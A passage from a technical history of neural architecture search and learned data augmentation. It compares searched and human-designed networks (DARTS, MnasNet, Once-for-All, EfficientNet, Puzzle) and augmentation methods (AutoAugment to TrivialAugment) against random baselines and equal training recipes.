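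Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 points would account for about a quarter of that variance. The best of the 214 scored 0.53 points above the average. On these figures, retraining would reduce that lead by about 0.13 points, to about 0.4.

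Averaging several new training runs of the winning architecture removes this error. Liu and colleagues did this for DARTS, with ten runs on CIFAR-10, but many others did not. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 search papers from major conferences, and all but two reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search. None of the 12 supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

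New seeds do not help if a design suits only one dataset. On Penn Treebank, the DARTS cell had a perplexity of 55.7 (lower is better), against 58.3 for a carefully tuned LSTM, a human-designed recurrent cell from 1997. On WikiText-2, another text dataset, the LSTM did better, with 65.9 against 69.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that Penn Treebank was too small for the search to find a cell that transfers well. Image results were similar. Seven of the eight methods that Yang and colleagues tested had a higher average accuracy than random sampling on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which developers had tuned them. On the other four datasets, random sampling did better in 12 of 32 comparisons.

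### Unequal training recipes

A searched network can also outperform a human design because its developers trained it better. Unlike a gain from overfitting, this gain is real and persists across new seeds, but it comes from the training recipe, which would improve a human design too.

The tuned LSTM is the clearest case. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned the training settings of existing recurrent networks with unusual care. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the tuned LSTM's perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank beat the 64.0 of Zoph and Le's searched cell at about the same size. It also beat the 62.4 that Zoph and Le reported themselves. Tuning an old design properly had improved results more than a year of progress attributed to architecture. Later searched cells did beat this LSTM, and Liu and colleagues took the DARTS result as proof that architecture search adds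 something to tuning. Li and Talwalkar's table weakens that claim, because it includes an LSTM tuned by random search with early stopping that reached 56.3, within 0.6 points of DARTS.

The searched cells were just as sensitive to their training recipes. Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8 for the ENAS cell. Liu and colleagues got 63.1 with the ENAS team's released code, and 58.6 when they trained the same cell with their own recipe.

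To measure how much the training recipe matters for image classification, Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The fullest recipe added longer training, wider layers and several techniques against overfitting, such as blanking out a square of each training image. It raised accuracy by over three points compared with the plain recipe, whereas the largest gain that any of the eight search methods had made over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

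### Search spaces in which almost everything is good

The 214 random networks from the DARTS space had an average accuracy of 97.03%, with a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS network scored 97.24%, less than one standard deviation above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, nearly one in five random networks would do as well. Even a perfect search of this space could not have gained much.

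Most of the networks' accuracy came from the human design of the search space. To test how much the choice of operations mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the list with a deliberately poor one, which included plain 11×11 filters that use many weights for little benefit. The average accuracy of 56 random networks fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed arrangement of cells mattered more than the operations inside them. The number of cells, also a human choice, affected accuracy more than the searched part did.

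*On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) examined cells that various search methods had found in the popular search spaces. Large parts of a cell could change with almost no effect on accuracy. Searching separately for the cell that shrinks the image, a standard practice since NASNet, greatly complicated the search space but barely improved the results. The parts that mattered tended to follow the same simple patterns, whichever method had found them. Wan and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover truly novel architectures in such spaces.

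Benchmark overfitting makes a search look better than it is, whereas a narrow search space makes it look unnecessary, since a random choice gives nearly the same network. Neither shows that search is useless in general. White and colleagues note that random search does well mainly in highly engineered spaces, because $k$ random trials can be expected to find a design in the top $100/k$ percent, which is good enough when a large fraction of designs are strong. They cite other work in which random search did poorly on large spaces. But a larger space also contains more bad designs, so the search needs more trials or more accurate scores, which again increases the compute required. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) made a fair comparison of weight sharing with 15 to 30 random networks of nearly equal running speed, using similar total compute, on a series of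 progressively harder spaces.

A wider search space still contains only what its designers thought to include. Language models that write code can propose designs outside any fixed list, though people did not use them this way until 2023.

### How the field responded

The most substantial response was the tabular benchmark. NAS-Bench-101, published by Ying and colleagues in 2019, lists the accuracy of each of the 423,624 convolutional cells in a small search space. A search method can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it, so a researcher can repeat a search hundreds of times with very little computation. *NATS-Bench* (2020) covered network size as well as structure, and compared 13 methods, including random search. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) combined tables with surrogate benchmarks, in which a trained model predicts the accuracy of untrained designs. Its subtitle, "NAS Evaluation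 is (Now) Surprisingly Easy", is a reply to the title of Yang and colleagues' paper.

These benchmarks largely solve the problem of unequal training recipes, since all methods are compared using the same table of results, and they make it practical to average over many searches. They also let researchers test weight sharing. *Generative Adversarial Neural Architecture Search* (2021) did this on NAS-Bench-101 and found that scores from a shared network generally led to worse designs than true accuracies did. But the benchmarks do little about narrow search spaces. A complete table is feasible only if the space is small and the networks train quickly, and NAS-Bench-101 allows just three operations. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a method would work well on large models.

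Researchers also drew up best-practice checklists. Yang and colleagues asked for results with and without training tricks, the average accuracy of random networks from the same space, several datasets, published seeds, and a search budget that includes the computation used to tune the search method. Li and Talwalkar proposed measuring a method's value by the extra computation random search would need to match it, which practitioners could compare with their own computing costs. White and colleagues still recommended a random baseline in 2023. Such rules can expose inflated gains, and some later work follows the same logic. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), for example, starts a conventional search from a design written by a language model but excludes that design when choosing the final result, so that the search isn't credited for a good starting point.

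White and colleagues, who surveyed 1,000 papers, were also more positive about the record as a whole, claiming that architecture search had already outpaced the best human designs on many tasks. Their claim is compatible with the random baselines because it concerns finished networks, while the baselines measure how much the search contributed. But a searched network can hold a record because people gave it a good search space, a strong training recipe or more weights, and a list of records does not separate these causes. The claim also leaves open whether searched networks pass the tests of scale and adoption.

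## Architecture search for phones and cheaper inference, 2018–2026

Architecture search had its clearest success on phones, where a network has to be fast as well as accurate. The early searched networks were slow. Google's *MnasNet* (2018) compares a phone-sized NASNet-A with MobileNetV1, a human design. The two need about the same number of multiply-add operations per image (564 million for NASNet-A and 575 million for MobileNetV1), but on a Pixel 1 phone NASNet-A took 183 milliseconds (ms) per image and MobileNetV1 took 113 ms. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *FBNet*, attribute NASNet's slowness to its fragmented cells, which are poorly suited to phone hardware. From 2018, several teams therefore included measured running time, or latency, in what the search optimizes.

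### Measured latency in the reward

The MnasNet search used the same kind of controller as NASNet's. It trained each candidate for five passes through ImageNet, timed it on a real Pixel 1, and combined the two measurements into one reward:

$$R(m) = \text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

Here $\text{ACC}(m)$ is the accuracy of network $m$, $\text{LAT}(m)$ is its latency, and $T$ is the target latency, which was 75 ms. The exponent $w$ determines how strongly latency affects the reward relative to accuracy. Google's team had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and wanted both versions to receive the same reward. This requires $1.05 \times 2^w = 1$, which gives $w \approx -0.07$. A network with 75% accuracy at 75 ms then scores 0.75, and one that takes 150 ms needs 78.7% accuracy to match it.

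The search space stayed close to MobileNetV2, a human design. MobileNetV2's main building block, the inverted bottleneck, widens its input, filters each channel separately and narrows the result. The controller could choose a different type of layer for each section of the network, whereas NASNet had repeated the same cells throughout. It could also add or remove one layer per section and change the number of filters by a quarter.

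After evaluating about 8,000 candidates, the search produced MnasNet-A1, which reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a latency of 78 ms. MobileNetV2 reached 72.0% at 75 ms, and a widened version reached 74.7% at 143 ms. Some of the gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed module that strengthens or weakens whole channels depending on the image. When Google's team removed this module from the search space, the best network reached 74.5% at 77 ms, so the module accounts for about 0.7 of the 3.2 points gained over MobileNetV2.

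### Reducing the cost

The MnasNet search used 64 of Google's TPU chips for four and a half days, or about 6,900 chip-hours. Other teams have estimated the equivalent GPU time. Cai, Zhu and Han (2018) estimate 40,000 GPU-hours in *ProxylessNAS*, while Wu and colleagues estimate 91,000. Both assume 8,000 networks and five passes each, so the estimates differ only because the teams disagree about how long one pass takes.

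ProxylessNAS and FBNet use weight sharing, as DARTS does. DARTS runs every candidate operation at once, so it needs too much memory to search on ImageNet directly. ProxylessNAS gives each operation a probability and, for each batch of images, samples and runs only one operation per layer. To adjust the probabilities, it samples two operations at a time and compares them. Its memory use therefore stays near that of an ordinary network, however many candidates there are.

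Both methods also needed a gradient for latency, which a stopwatch cannot supply. They obtained one by assuming that a network's latency is the sum of its layers' latencies:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{LAT}] = \sum_{l} \sum_{i} p_{l,i}\, F(o_{l,i})$$

where $p_{l,i}$ is the probability of choosing operation $o_{l,i}$ in layer $l$, and $F$ is that operation's time on the target device. If a layer has two equally likely options that take 2 ms and 6 ms, its expected latency is 4 ms. Raising the faster option's probability to 75% lowers this to 3 ms, so the search can follow the slope. Wu and colleagues timed a few hundred operations on a Samsung Galaxy S8 and could then estimate the latency of any of about 10^21 networks from a table.

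The ProxylessNAS search took 200 GPU-hours and the FBNet search took 216. ProxylessNAS reached 74.6% accuracy at 78 ms on the Pixel 1. On the Galaxy S8, one FBNet model reached 74.9% accuracy at 28.1 ms, while the human-designed ShuffleNetV2 took 33.3 ms for the same accuracy. The comparison is useful because Wu and colleagues timed both networks with the same software, although they took ShuffleNetV2's accuracy from its original paper.

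A further experiment with ProxylessNAS tested the effect of the latency term. Without it, the search found a network that took 158 ms to run. Narrowing that network until it ran in 83 ms reduced its accuracy to 71.8%, below MobileNetV2's. With the latency term, the search found a network that ran in 79 ms with 74.2% accuracy, 2.4 points higher than the narrowed network.

ProxylessNAS still had to search and train again for every new device. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, moved nearly all of this work into a single training run:

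1. They trained one large network with the greatest depth, width and filter size allowed.
2. They continued training while sampling smaller networks from inside it, first with smaller filters, then with fewer layers, then with fewer channels. The large network's outputs served as additional training targets for the small ones.
3. They measured the accuracy of 16,000 of these subnetworks and trained a small predictor on the results.
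4. For each device, they built a latency table and ran an evolutionary search using only the two predictions. The chosen subnetwork could run without further training.

The first two steps of Once-for-All took about 1,200 GPU-hours, and the accuracy measurements took 40. The resulting network contains more than 10^19 subnetworks. Unlike ENAS and DARTS, Once-for-All deploys the weights it used for scoring, so a candidate's score applies to the network that people will run.

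The table's figures for accuracy, latency on a Pixel 1 and computation come from the Once-for-All paper. The last column is for 40 deployments, each with its own search or training run if the method needs one.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Latency | Search, GPU-hours | Total for 40 deployments, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (human) | 72.0% | 66 ms | 0 | 6,000 |
| MobileNetV2, trained longer | 73.5% | 66 ms | 0 | 48,000 |
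| MnasNet, early version | 74.0% | 70 ms | 40,000 | 1,600,000 |
| ProxylessNAS | 74.6% | 71 ms | 200 | 20,000 |
| FBNet-C | 74.9% | not given | 216 | 23,000 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 75.2% | 58 ms | not given | 7,200 |
| Once-for-All | 76.0% | 58 ms | 40 | 1,200 |

The totals overstate Once-for-All's advantage, since a company could train MobileNetV2 once and install it on 40 kinds of phone. Latencies also vary between papers, even for the same network on the same phone model, so they can be compared only within one set of measurements.

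The same experiments give an estimate of how much the search itself added. An unsearched subnetwork with uniform settings reached 74.8% accuracy with 226 million operations, while the searched one reached 76.0% with 230 million. Both came from the same training run, so the 1.2-point gap cannot be due to unequal training recipes, a frequent fault in earlier comparisons. The searched subnetwork beat MobileNetV2 by 4.0 points, but by only 2.5 when MobileNetV2 got eight times its usual training, about as much as the whole Once-for-All network received. Part of that 2.5-point gap came from inherited weights, since the searched networks were less accurate when trained from scratch.

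### MobileNetV3 and its successors

Google's next phone network combined automated search with manual design. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), the larger of its two versions started from MnasNet-A1. An algorithm called NetAdapt then trimmed it repeatedly. At each step, NetAdapt generated variants at least 1% faster, trained each briefly, and kept the one that lost the least accuracy per millisecond saved. For the smaller version, the team ran a new search with $w = -0.15$, because the accuracy of small networks changes faster with latency.

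People then made changes that the search space did not allow. They moved an expensive layer near the end of the network to a point where the image had shrunk to a single position. This made two other layers unnecessary, and removing them as well brought the total saving to 7 ms. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2 ms. They also replaced the activation function swish with h-swish, a version that uses straight-line segments and runs faster on phones. Using h-swish in the deeper half of the network raised accuracy by 0.7 points over the simplest alternative and added about 1 ms. Without the optimized implementation they wrote for it, it would have taken 6 ms longer.

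The larger MobileNetV3 matched MnasNet-A1's 75.2% accuracy and ran in 51 ms instead of 71. The two layer changes account for 9 of the 20 ms saved, and most of the rest presumably came from NetAdapt. The team measured these savings at different stages, so they do not add up exactly, but manual work clearly contributed a large share. The speed advantage also depended on the task. In object detection, MobileNetV3 was 27% faster than MobileNetV2 at nearly the same accuracy after the team halved the channels in MobileNetV3's last layers. In labelling every pixel of street scenes, where neither network was trimmed this way, it was only about 9% faster and slightly less accurate.

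Google again combined human design with search in MobileNetV4 (2024). People designed a flexible building block and a fast form of attention, and a search arranged them. Google reported that the networks came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and speed on phone processors, graphics chips and several specialized accelerators. If that result holds generally, there is less reason to run a separate search for every device, because one family of networks would serve most of them.

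Practitioners have adopted these networks without running any search themselves. *Hybrid Deep Learning for Traceability and Classification of Industrial Slate Tiles* (2026), for example, classifies tiles with MobileNetV3, a small searched network released seven years earlier. One application paper is weak evidence of how common this is.

### EfficientNet and the human designs that followed

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, tried to carry the success on phones over to large networks. They reused MnasNet's search space and reward but replaced latency with the number of operations, since they had no particular device in mind. The search produced a small network, EfficientNet-B0. They then enlarged it with a rule that multiplies depth by $1.2^{\phi}$, width by $1.1^{\phi}$ and image resolution by $1.15^{\phi}$, where $\phi$ grows with the computing budget. Operations grow with depth and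 with the squares of width and resolution, so each increase of $\phi$ by 1 roughly doubles them:

$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.92$$

Tan and Le found the three constants by trying a small grid of values on B0, because tuning them on a large network would have taken too much computation. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations, while ResNet-50, a human design from 2015, reached 76.0% with 4.1 billion. The largest version, B7, equalled the record of 84.3% with 8.4 times fewer weights than the network that had set it.

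Part of EfficientNet's lead over ResNet came from newer training methods. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) applied modern methods, including those used for EfficientNet, to a ResNet and raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing the architecture. EfficientNet-B4 had beaten ResNet-50 by 6.7 points with a similar number of operations. If ResNet-50 gained as much from better training as the ResNet in the 2021 paper, nearly half of that lead would disappear. This estimate is rough because the two ResNets differ in size.

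Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, trained EfficientNet and their own RegNet networks under comparable settings. Their method lies between manual design and search. They sampled 500 networks from a space of about 10^18, trained each for ten passes through ImageNet, and looked for what the good ones had in common. They then narrowed the space by hand and sampled again. For example, they found that using the same value for one setting in every stage of the network didn't affect accuracy, and that requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the last improved it. The good networks could be described by a simple rule in which block widths grow linearly through the network and are then rounded to a few values.

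RegNet models outperformed EfficientNet at equal numbers of operations, except among the smallest networks, where EfficientNet was still better. They also ran up to five times faster on GPUs. GPU time depends heavily on how many intermediate values a network produces, and the EfficientNet search had not measured that number. Radosavovic and colleagues also found that their best networks did not use the inverted bottleneck, a block that EfficientNet had inherited from MnasNet's search space, which had taken it from MobileNetV2. A search limited to spaces built around that block could hardly have discovered this.

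EfficientNet was not especially fast on phones either. Cai, Gan and colleagues found a network that was 2.6 times faster than EfficientNet-B2 on the Pixel 1 and 0.3 points more accurate. For larger networks, manual design regained the lead. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by hand from standard convolutional parts. It reached 87.8% on ImageNet, which was competitive with vision Transformers. The gap between this score and EfficientNet's 84.3% does not measure the difference between the architectures, because ConvNeXt was pretrained on a much larger set of images. But the result did show that a leading convolutional network no longer needed a searched design.

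On phones, searched networks kept an accuracy advantage of perhaps one to three points at equal latency. EfficientNet's savings in operations became much smaller when competing networks were trained the same way, and its larger versions ran slower than those networks on GPUs.

### Search after pretraining in language models

Language models have a similar problem with running costs. To produce each new word, a Transformer reads its weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier words. For long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the weights. A company that serves a model to millions of users can therefore save a great deal by making it faster, even after training.

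NVIDIA's Puzzle, published in 2024, starts from a trained model and searches for cheaper replacements for its parts. For every layer, it prepares alternatives such as attention with a smaller cache, a narrower feed-forward block (the part that processes each position separately), or no block at all. Each alternative learns to imitate the output of the part it would replace, which needs little computation and can happen in parallel. The program then scores the alternatives inside the full model and measures their speed and memory use on the target GPU. With $x_{l,j}$ equal to 1 if layer $l$ uses alternative $j$ and 0 otherwise, the choice becomes

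$$\max_{x} \sum_{l,j} s_{l,j}\, x_{l,j} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{l,j} c_{l,j}\, x_{l,j} \le C, \quad \sum_j x_{l,j} = 1 \text{ for every } l$$

where $s_{l,j}$ is the quality score, $c_{l,j}$ the measured cost and $C$ the budget. An integer-programming solver can handle this quickly. The formula assumes that the effects of separate replacements add up, much as FBNet assumed for latency, so NVIDIA trains the assembled model further to repair the errors.

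NVIDIA used this method to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights into Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B. NVIDIA reports that the new model produces 2.17 times as much text per second as the original, fits on one H100 GPU and keeps 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. The further training used about 45 billion tokens (pieces of words), or 0.3% of the 15 trillion used for the original. NVIDIA later used a similar method to derive a model with 253 billion weights from the Llama model with 405 billion.

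NVIDIA presented Jet-Nemotron in 2025. Its team included Han Cai and Song Han, two of the researchers behind ProxylessNAS and Once-for-All. They took a pretrained model, froze its feed-forward blocks, and used a network containing both full and linear attention to learn which layers needed full attention. The other layers received linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. People designed a new linear-attention block for these layers, and a final search set its dimensions according to measured speed. NVIDIA reports up to 53.6 times the generation throughput of a Qwen3 model of similar size, with comparable or better accuracy. That figure applies to very long texts, where the cache is the main bottleneck. Most of the gain comes from replacing full attention, an idea that people had already developed, while the search mainly decided which layers could do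 without it.

Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops, searched before pretraining instead. For its LFM2 models (2025), it tested candidate architectures for quality, speed and memory use on the kinds of processor that would run them. The search produced a simple design. In the version with 1.2 billion weights, ten of the 16 blocks use short convolutions, which combine information only from nearby words, and six use attention. Liquid AI reports up to twice the speed of similar-sized models on ordinary processors, and it kept the architecture for LFM2.5, released in January 2026.

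The developers measured all these throughput figures themselves, and each company chose the models and text lengths for its comparison. They compared the final product with another model but not with a random-search baseline, so it is unclear how much worse a careful engineer would have done with the same list of replacement parts and the same latency measurements.

### Why cheaper inference suits search

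It is hard for people to predict how fast a network will run on a given device, and *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2020) gives this as the reason search became common in this area. Wu and colleagues ran the same search for two phones, then tested each resulting network on the other phone. On an iPhone X, the network found for the Galaxy S8 took 27.5 ms, while the one found for the iPhone took 19.8 ms with almost the same accuracy. In the Once-for-All experiments, the network for one programmable chip used only 3×3 filters because the chip had a circuit matched to that size, while more than half of the filters chosen for an Intel processor were larger. An engineer who knew the chip's circuit could have guessed that 3×3 filters would suit it, but few people know every processor that well.

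Latency is also easy to measure accurately. ProxylessNAS predicted the latency of new networks on a Pixel 1 with a typical error of 0.75 ms, about 1% of its chosen network's 78 ms latency. Accuracy is harder to estimate, but these searches could score it on ImageNet itself or, as in Puzzle, inside the pretrained model. MnasNet had found that small substitutes such as CIFAR-10 did not work when latency mattered, because the networks had to be enlarged before use, which changed their latency.

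Architecture search also makes economic sense for phones, because a more efficient network on millions of devices saves computation every time it runs. These savings can justify the cost of a search even for a language model that is trained only once, if enough people use it.

Finally, these searches evaluate networks at or near the size people will use. EfficientNet instead searched only small networks and used a rule to produce the large ones. It also counted operations instead of measuring latency. Either change could explain why it lost the lead on larger networks, and the published comparisons do not separate their effects.

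## Learned data augmentation and its simpler successors, 2018–2021

Tan and Le trained EfficientNet with AutoAugment, a procedure for altering training images that was learned through a search unrelated to the network's architecture. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reports that this added 0.4 points to the ImageNet accuracy of the largest version.

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples while keeping their labels. A mirrored photograph of a car still shows a car, so it can serve as an extra example, and it makes the originals harder to memorize. Which alterations help depends on the data. Mirroring works for the photographs in CIFAR-10 but not for handwritten digits. A better scheme makes the finished network more accurate without making it slower. People had always chosen the alterations by hand, and *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues,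 2018) notes that the usual scheme for ImageNet was still the one from 2012 with small changes.

### AutoAugment

AutoAugment searches over policies. A policy has five sub-policies, and each sub-policy applies two operations in order, such as a rotation followed by a change of contrast. Every operation has a probability (11 possible values) and a strength (ten possible values). With 16 operations to choose from, the number of policies is

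$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

During training, the program picks one sub-policy at random for each image. One sub-policy for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, slants the image with probability 0.9 and strength 7, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. An image assigned this sub-policy gets both changes 72% of the time, only the slant 18%, only the inversion 8%, and neither 2%.

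The search works like Zoph and Le's, except that the controller designs a policy instead of a network. It chooses an operation, probability and strength for each of the ten positions, making 30 choices in all. The program scores each policy by using it to train a small network with a fixed architecture. For CIFAR-10, this proxy task consists of 120 passes through 4,000 of the 50,000 training images.

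After testing about 15,000 policies, the program combines the best five into a single policy with 25 sub-policies, which people then use to train large networks on the full dataset. The search took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, where the proxy task used 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-10, the learned policy reduced the best network's error from 2.3% to 1.5%, below the previous record of 2.1%. The 2.3% already included Cutout, a human-designed augmentation that blanks out a square of each image. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.6%, and AmoebaNet-C's from 83.1% to 83.5%, a record for networks trained without extra data. The ImageNet policy also reduced error on five smaller datasets without a new search, for example from 6.4% to 5.2% on photographs of car models. The learned policies therefore did not seriously overfit to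 one dataset, although they worked best on data similar to those used in the search.

Cubuk and colleagues also tested 20 random policies with a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10. The random policies gave an average error of 3.1%, the same as Cutout alone, while the learned policy gave 2.6%. Keeping the learned operations but randomizing their probabilities and strengths gave 3.0%. In 2018, these results were good reason to think that the learned details mattered.

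### Cheaper searches for a policy

Within a year, two teams had cut the computation required about a thousandfold. *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on part of the data without augmentation, applied candidate policies to the remaining images, and kept the policies under which the network still classified well. This avoided training a network for each candidate. The researchers reasoned that such policies produce images resembling real ones of the same class. The search took 3.5 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 450 for ImageNet, on a newer type of GPU. The resulting policies matched AutoAugment for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but were slightly worse for the best CIFAR-10 network, with 1.8% error against AutoAugment's 1.5%.

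Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, trained 16 networks side by side. After every three passes through the training data, each network in the worst quarter copied the weights and augmentation settings of one in the best quarter, and the program then altered the copied settings. This produced a schedule that changes during training instead of a fixed policy. The search took five GPU-hours, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached an error of 1.46%, against 1.48% for AutoAugment. The search clearly beat random choice, which needed more than 250 trials to approach the accuracy of one 16-network run.

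By mid-2019, anyone with one GPU could learn an augmentation policy for CIFAR-10 in an afternoon, with little or no loss of accuracy. The compute required for search therefore can't explain the later shift to simpler methods.

### RandAugment and the size of the proxy

RandAugment, from a team that again included Cubuk, Zoph and Le, replaces the learned policy with two numbers, $N$ and $M$. For each image, it picks $N$ operations uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies each at strength $M$. This reduces the search space from about $10^{32}$ policies to about $10^2$ settings, so researchers can try a few settings on the full-size network and dataset, without a proxy task.

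The main experiment tested whether a small proxy can find the right augmentation strength. Cubuk and colleagues trained seven versions of one network on CIFAR-10, differing only in width, at strengths from 0 to 30. The best strength rose steadily with width, presumably because larger networks overfit more easily. They then trained one network on eight amounts of data, and the best strength rose with the amount of data. This was surprising, since small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. They suggest that strong distortions leave too little usable signal when there are few images.

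AutoAugment's proxy task used both a small network and a small dataset, so both effects pushed the search towards distortions that were too weak for the real task. The ImageNet results fit this account:

| Network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

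The best augmentation strength was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for EfficientNet-B5. AutoAugment's policy used the same strengths for every network, and its advantage over standard augmentation nearly disappeared on B5. On the proxy dataset used for its search, 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAugment reached 87.7% accuracy and RandAugment 86.8%, but AutoAugment lost this lead on larger tasks.

This is unusually direct evidence that poor transfer across scale can cancel the benefit of a search. It does not show that two numbers are better than a detailed policy, because only RandAugment's settings were chosen by testing on the large networks. The experiments leave open how well AutoAugment would have worked on EfficientNet with the same operations and probabilities but with all its strengths raised. Learning a separate probability for each operation improved RandAugment slightly on CIFAR-10, but required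 too much computation for large images.

Learned policies also kept a small lead in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. With one detector on the COCO dataset, AutoAugment scored 40.4 and RandAugment 40.1. AutoAugment used 15,000 GPU-hours of search and extra operations designed for this task, whereas RandAugment's search covered six settings.

### TrivialAugment under equal conditions

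RandAugment still needs several full training runs to choose $N$ and $M$. *UniformAugment* (2020) removed this tuning by drawing strengths at random, and reported results comparable to those of the learned policies. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) is simpler still and has nothing to learn or tune. It applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength from 0 to 30.

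To compare the methods fairly, they reran the published policies with their own code and training recipe. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs of a wide ResNet, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 97.03% ± 0.07 | 82.22% ± 0.25 |
| AutoAugment | 97.31% ± 0.22 | 82.91% ± 0.41 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 97.43% ± 0.09 | 83.27% ± 0.13 |
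| RandAugment | 97.12% ± 0.14 | 83.10% ± 0.32 |
| TrivialAugment, RandAugment's strength ranges | 97.46% ± 0.09 | 83.54% ± 0.12 |
| TrivialAugment, wider strength ranges | 97.46% ± 0.06 | 84.33% ± 0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences between TrivialAugment and the two learned policies were within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment was ahead, most clearly with the wider ranges. RandAugment's result is less certain because Müller and Hutter could not reproduce its published scores. They did try all 90 combinations of its $N$ and $M$ on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The best combination reached 96.42%, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with a single training run.

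The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. TrivialAugment reached 78.07% with ResNet-50, compared with a published 77.6% for AutoAugment, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment. But standard augmentation also scored higher in Müller and Hutter's setup, at 77.20% instead of the published 76.3%, so the training recipe could account for the whole lead. Their only comparison on ImageNet under a single recipe used a small EfficientNet and included no learned policy. TrivialAugment reached 78.99% in that comparison and RandAugment 78.75%. In object detection, TrivialAugment did not work without tuning.

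These results seem to contradict the 2018 test, in which random policies did much worse than the learned one. A likely reason is that the 2018 test used a weak form of randomness. Each random policy fixed its operations, probabilities and strengths for the whole training run, whereas TrivialAugment draws a new operation and strength for every image, so the training images vary far more. When Müller and Hutter always used the maximum strength instead of drawing it at random, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 83.54% to 82.98%. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019), which made the policy search differentiable, had already reported a much smaller gap, with an error of 2.6% for trained policies and 2.7% for randomly initialized ones.

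### Where the operations and ranges came from

RandAugment took its list of operations from AutoAugment, removing three and adding a "do nothing" option, and kept the same strength scale. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) notes that many later methods also adopted AutoAugment's search space. A defender of AutoAugment could therefore argue that its successors depended on it. The search would deserve some credit for TrivialAugment's success if the learned policy had supplied the list of operations and their strength ranges.

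AutoAugment's developers built its search space by hand before the search began. They took every function in a popular image-processing library that turns one image into another, added two published techniques, and set a range of strengths for each. The AutoAugment paper describes the search space as a main contribution and the search algorithm as replaceable. The search may have influenced which operations people later dropped. For instance, colour inversion was almost absent from the good CIFAR-10 policies, and RandAugment left it out. But inversion was common in the SVHN policies, and RandAugment did well on that dataset without it.

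A more direct test gives both methods the same list of operations and ranges. Using AutoAugment's list, TrivialAugment reached 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 83.34% on CIFAR-100, while AutoAugment's learned policy reached 97.31% and 82.91%. The controller's choices of pairings, probabilities and strengths therefore added no measurable accuracy to the hand-made list.

The exact list of operations mattered little either. Müller and Hutter tried TrivialAugment with seven lists, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 97.24% to 97.55%. The lowest score came from a list with dubious additions such as turning the image upside down. Removing four of the 14 operations at random also made little difference.

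Strength ranges mattered more, and the best ones again depended on network size. The wider ranges, which allow rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.8 points for the large network in the table but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.62% to 96.32% for the smaller one. So TrivialAugment avoids tuning only if someone has already chosen suitable ranges.

Learning can still help set the ranges for augmentation operations. *RangeAugment* (Mehta, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2022) adjusted them by gradient descent while the network trained, so people had to choose only one number, which set how closely the altered images should resemble the originals. With three operations (brightness, contrast and random noise), MobileNetV2 reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.7% with AutoAugment and 72.1% with RandAugment. The ranges, which people had previously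 fixed in advance, were worth learning at least for this network, and they could be learned on the full-size task.

RandAugment's design also drew on a result from policy search. Ho and colleagues had found that the strengths of different operations rose in a similar way during training, and Cubuk and colleagues cite this as a reason for using a single strength for all operations.

### Augmentation in later training recipes

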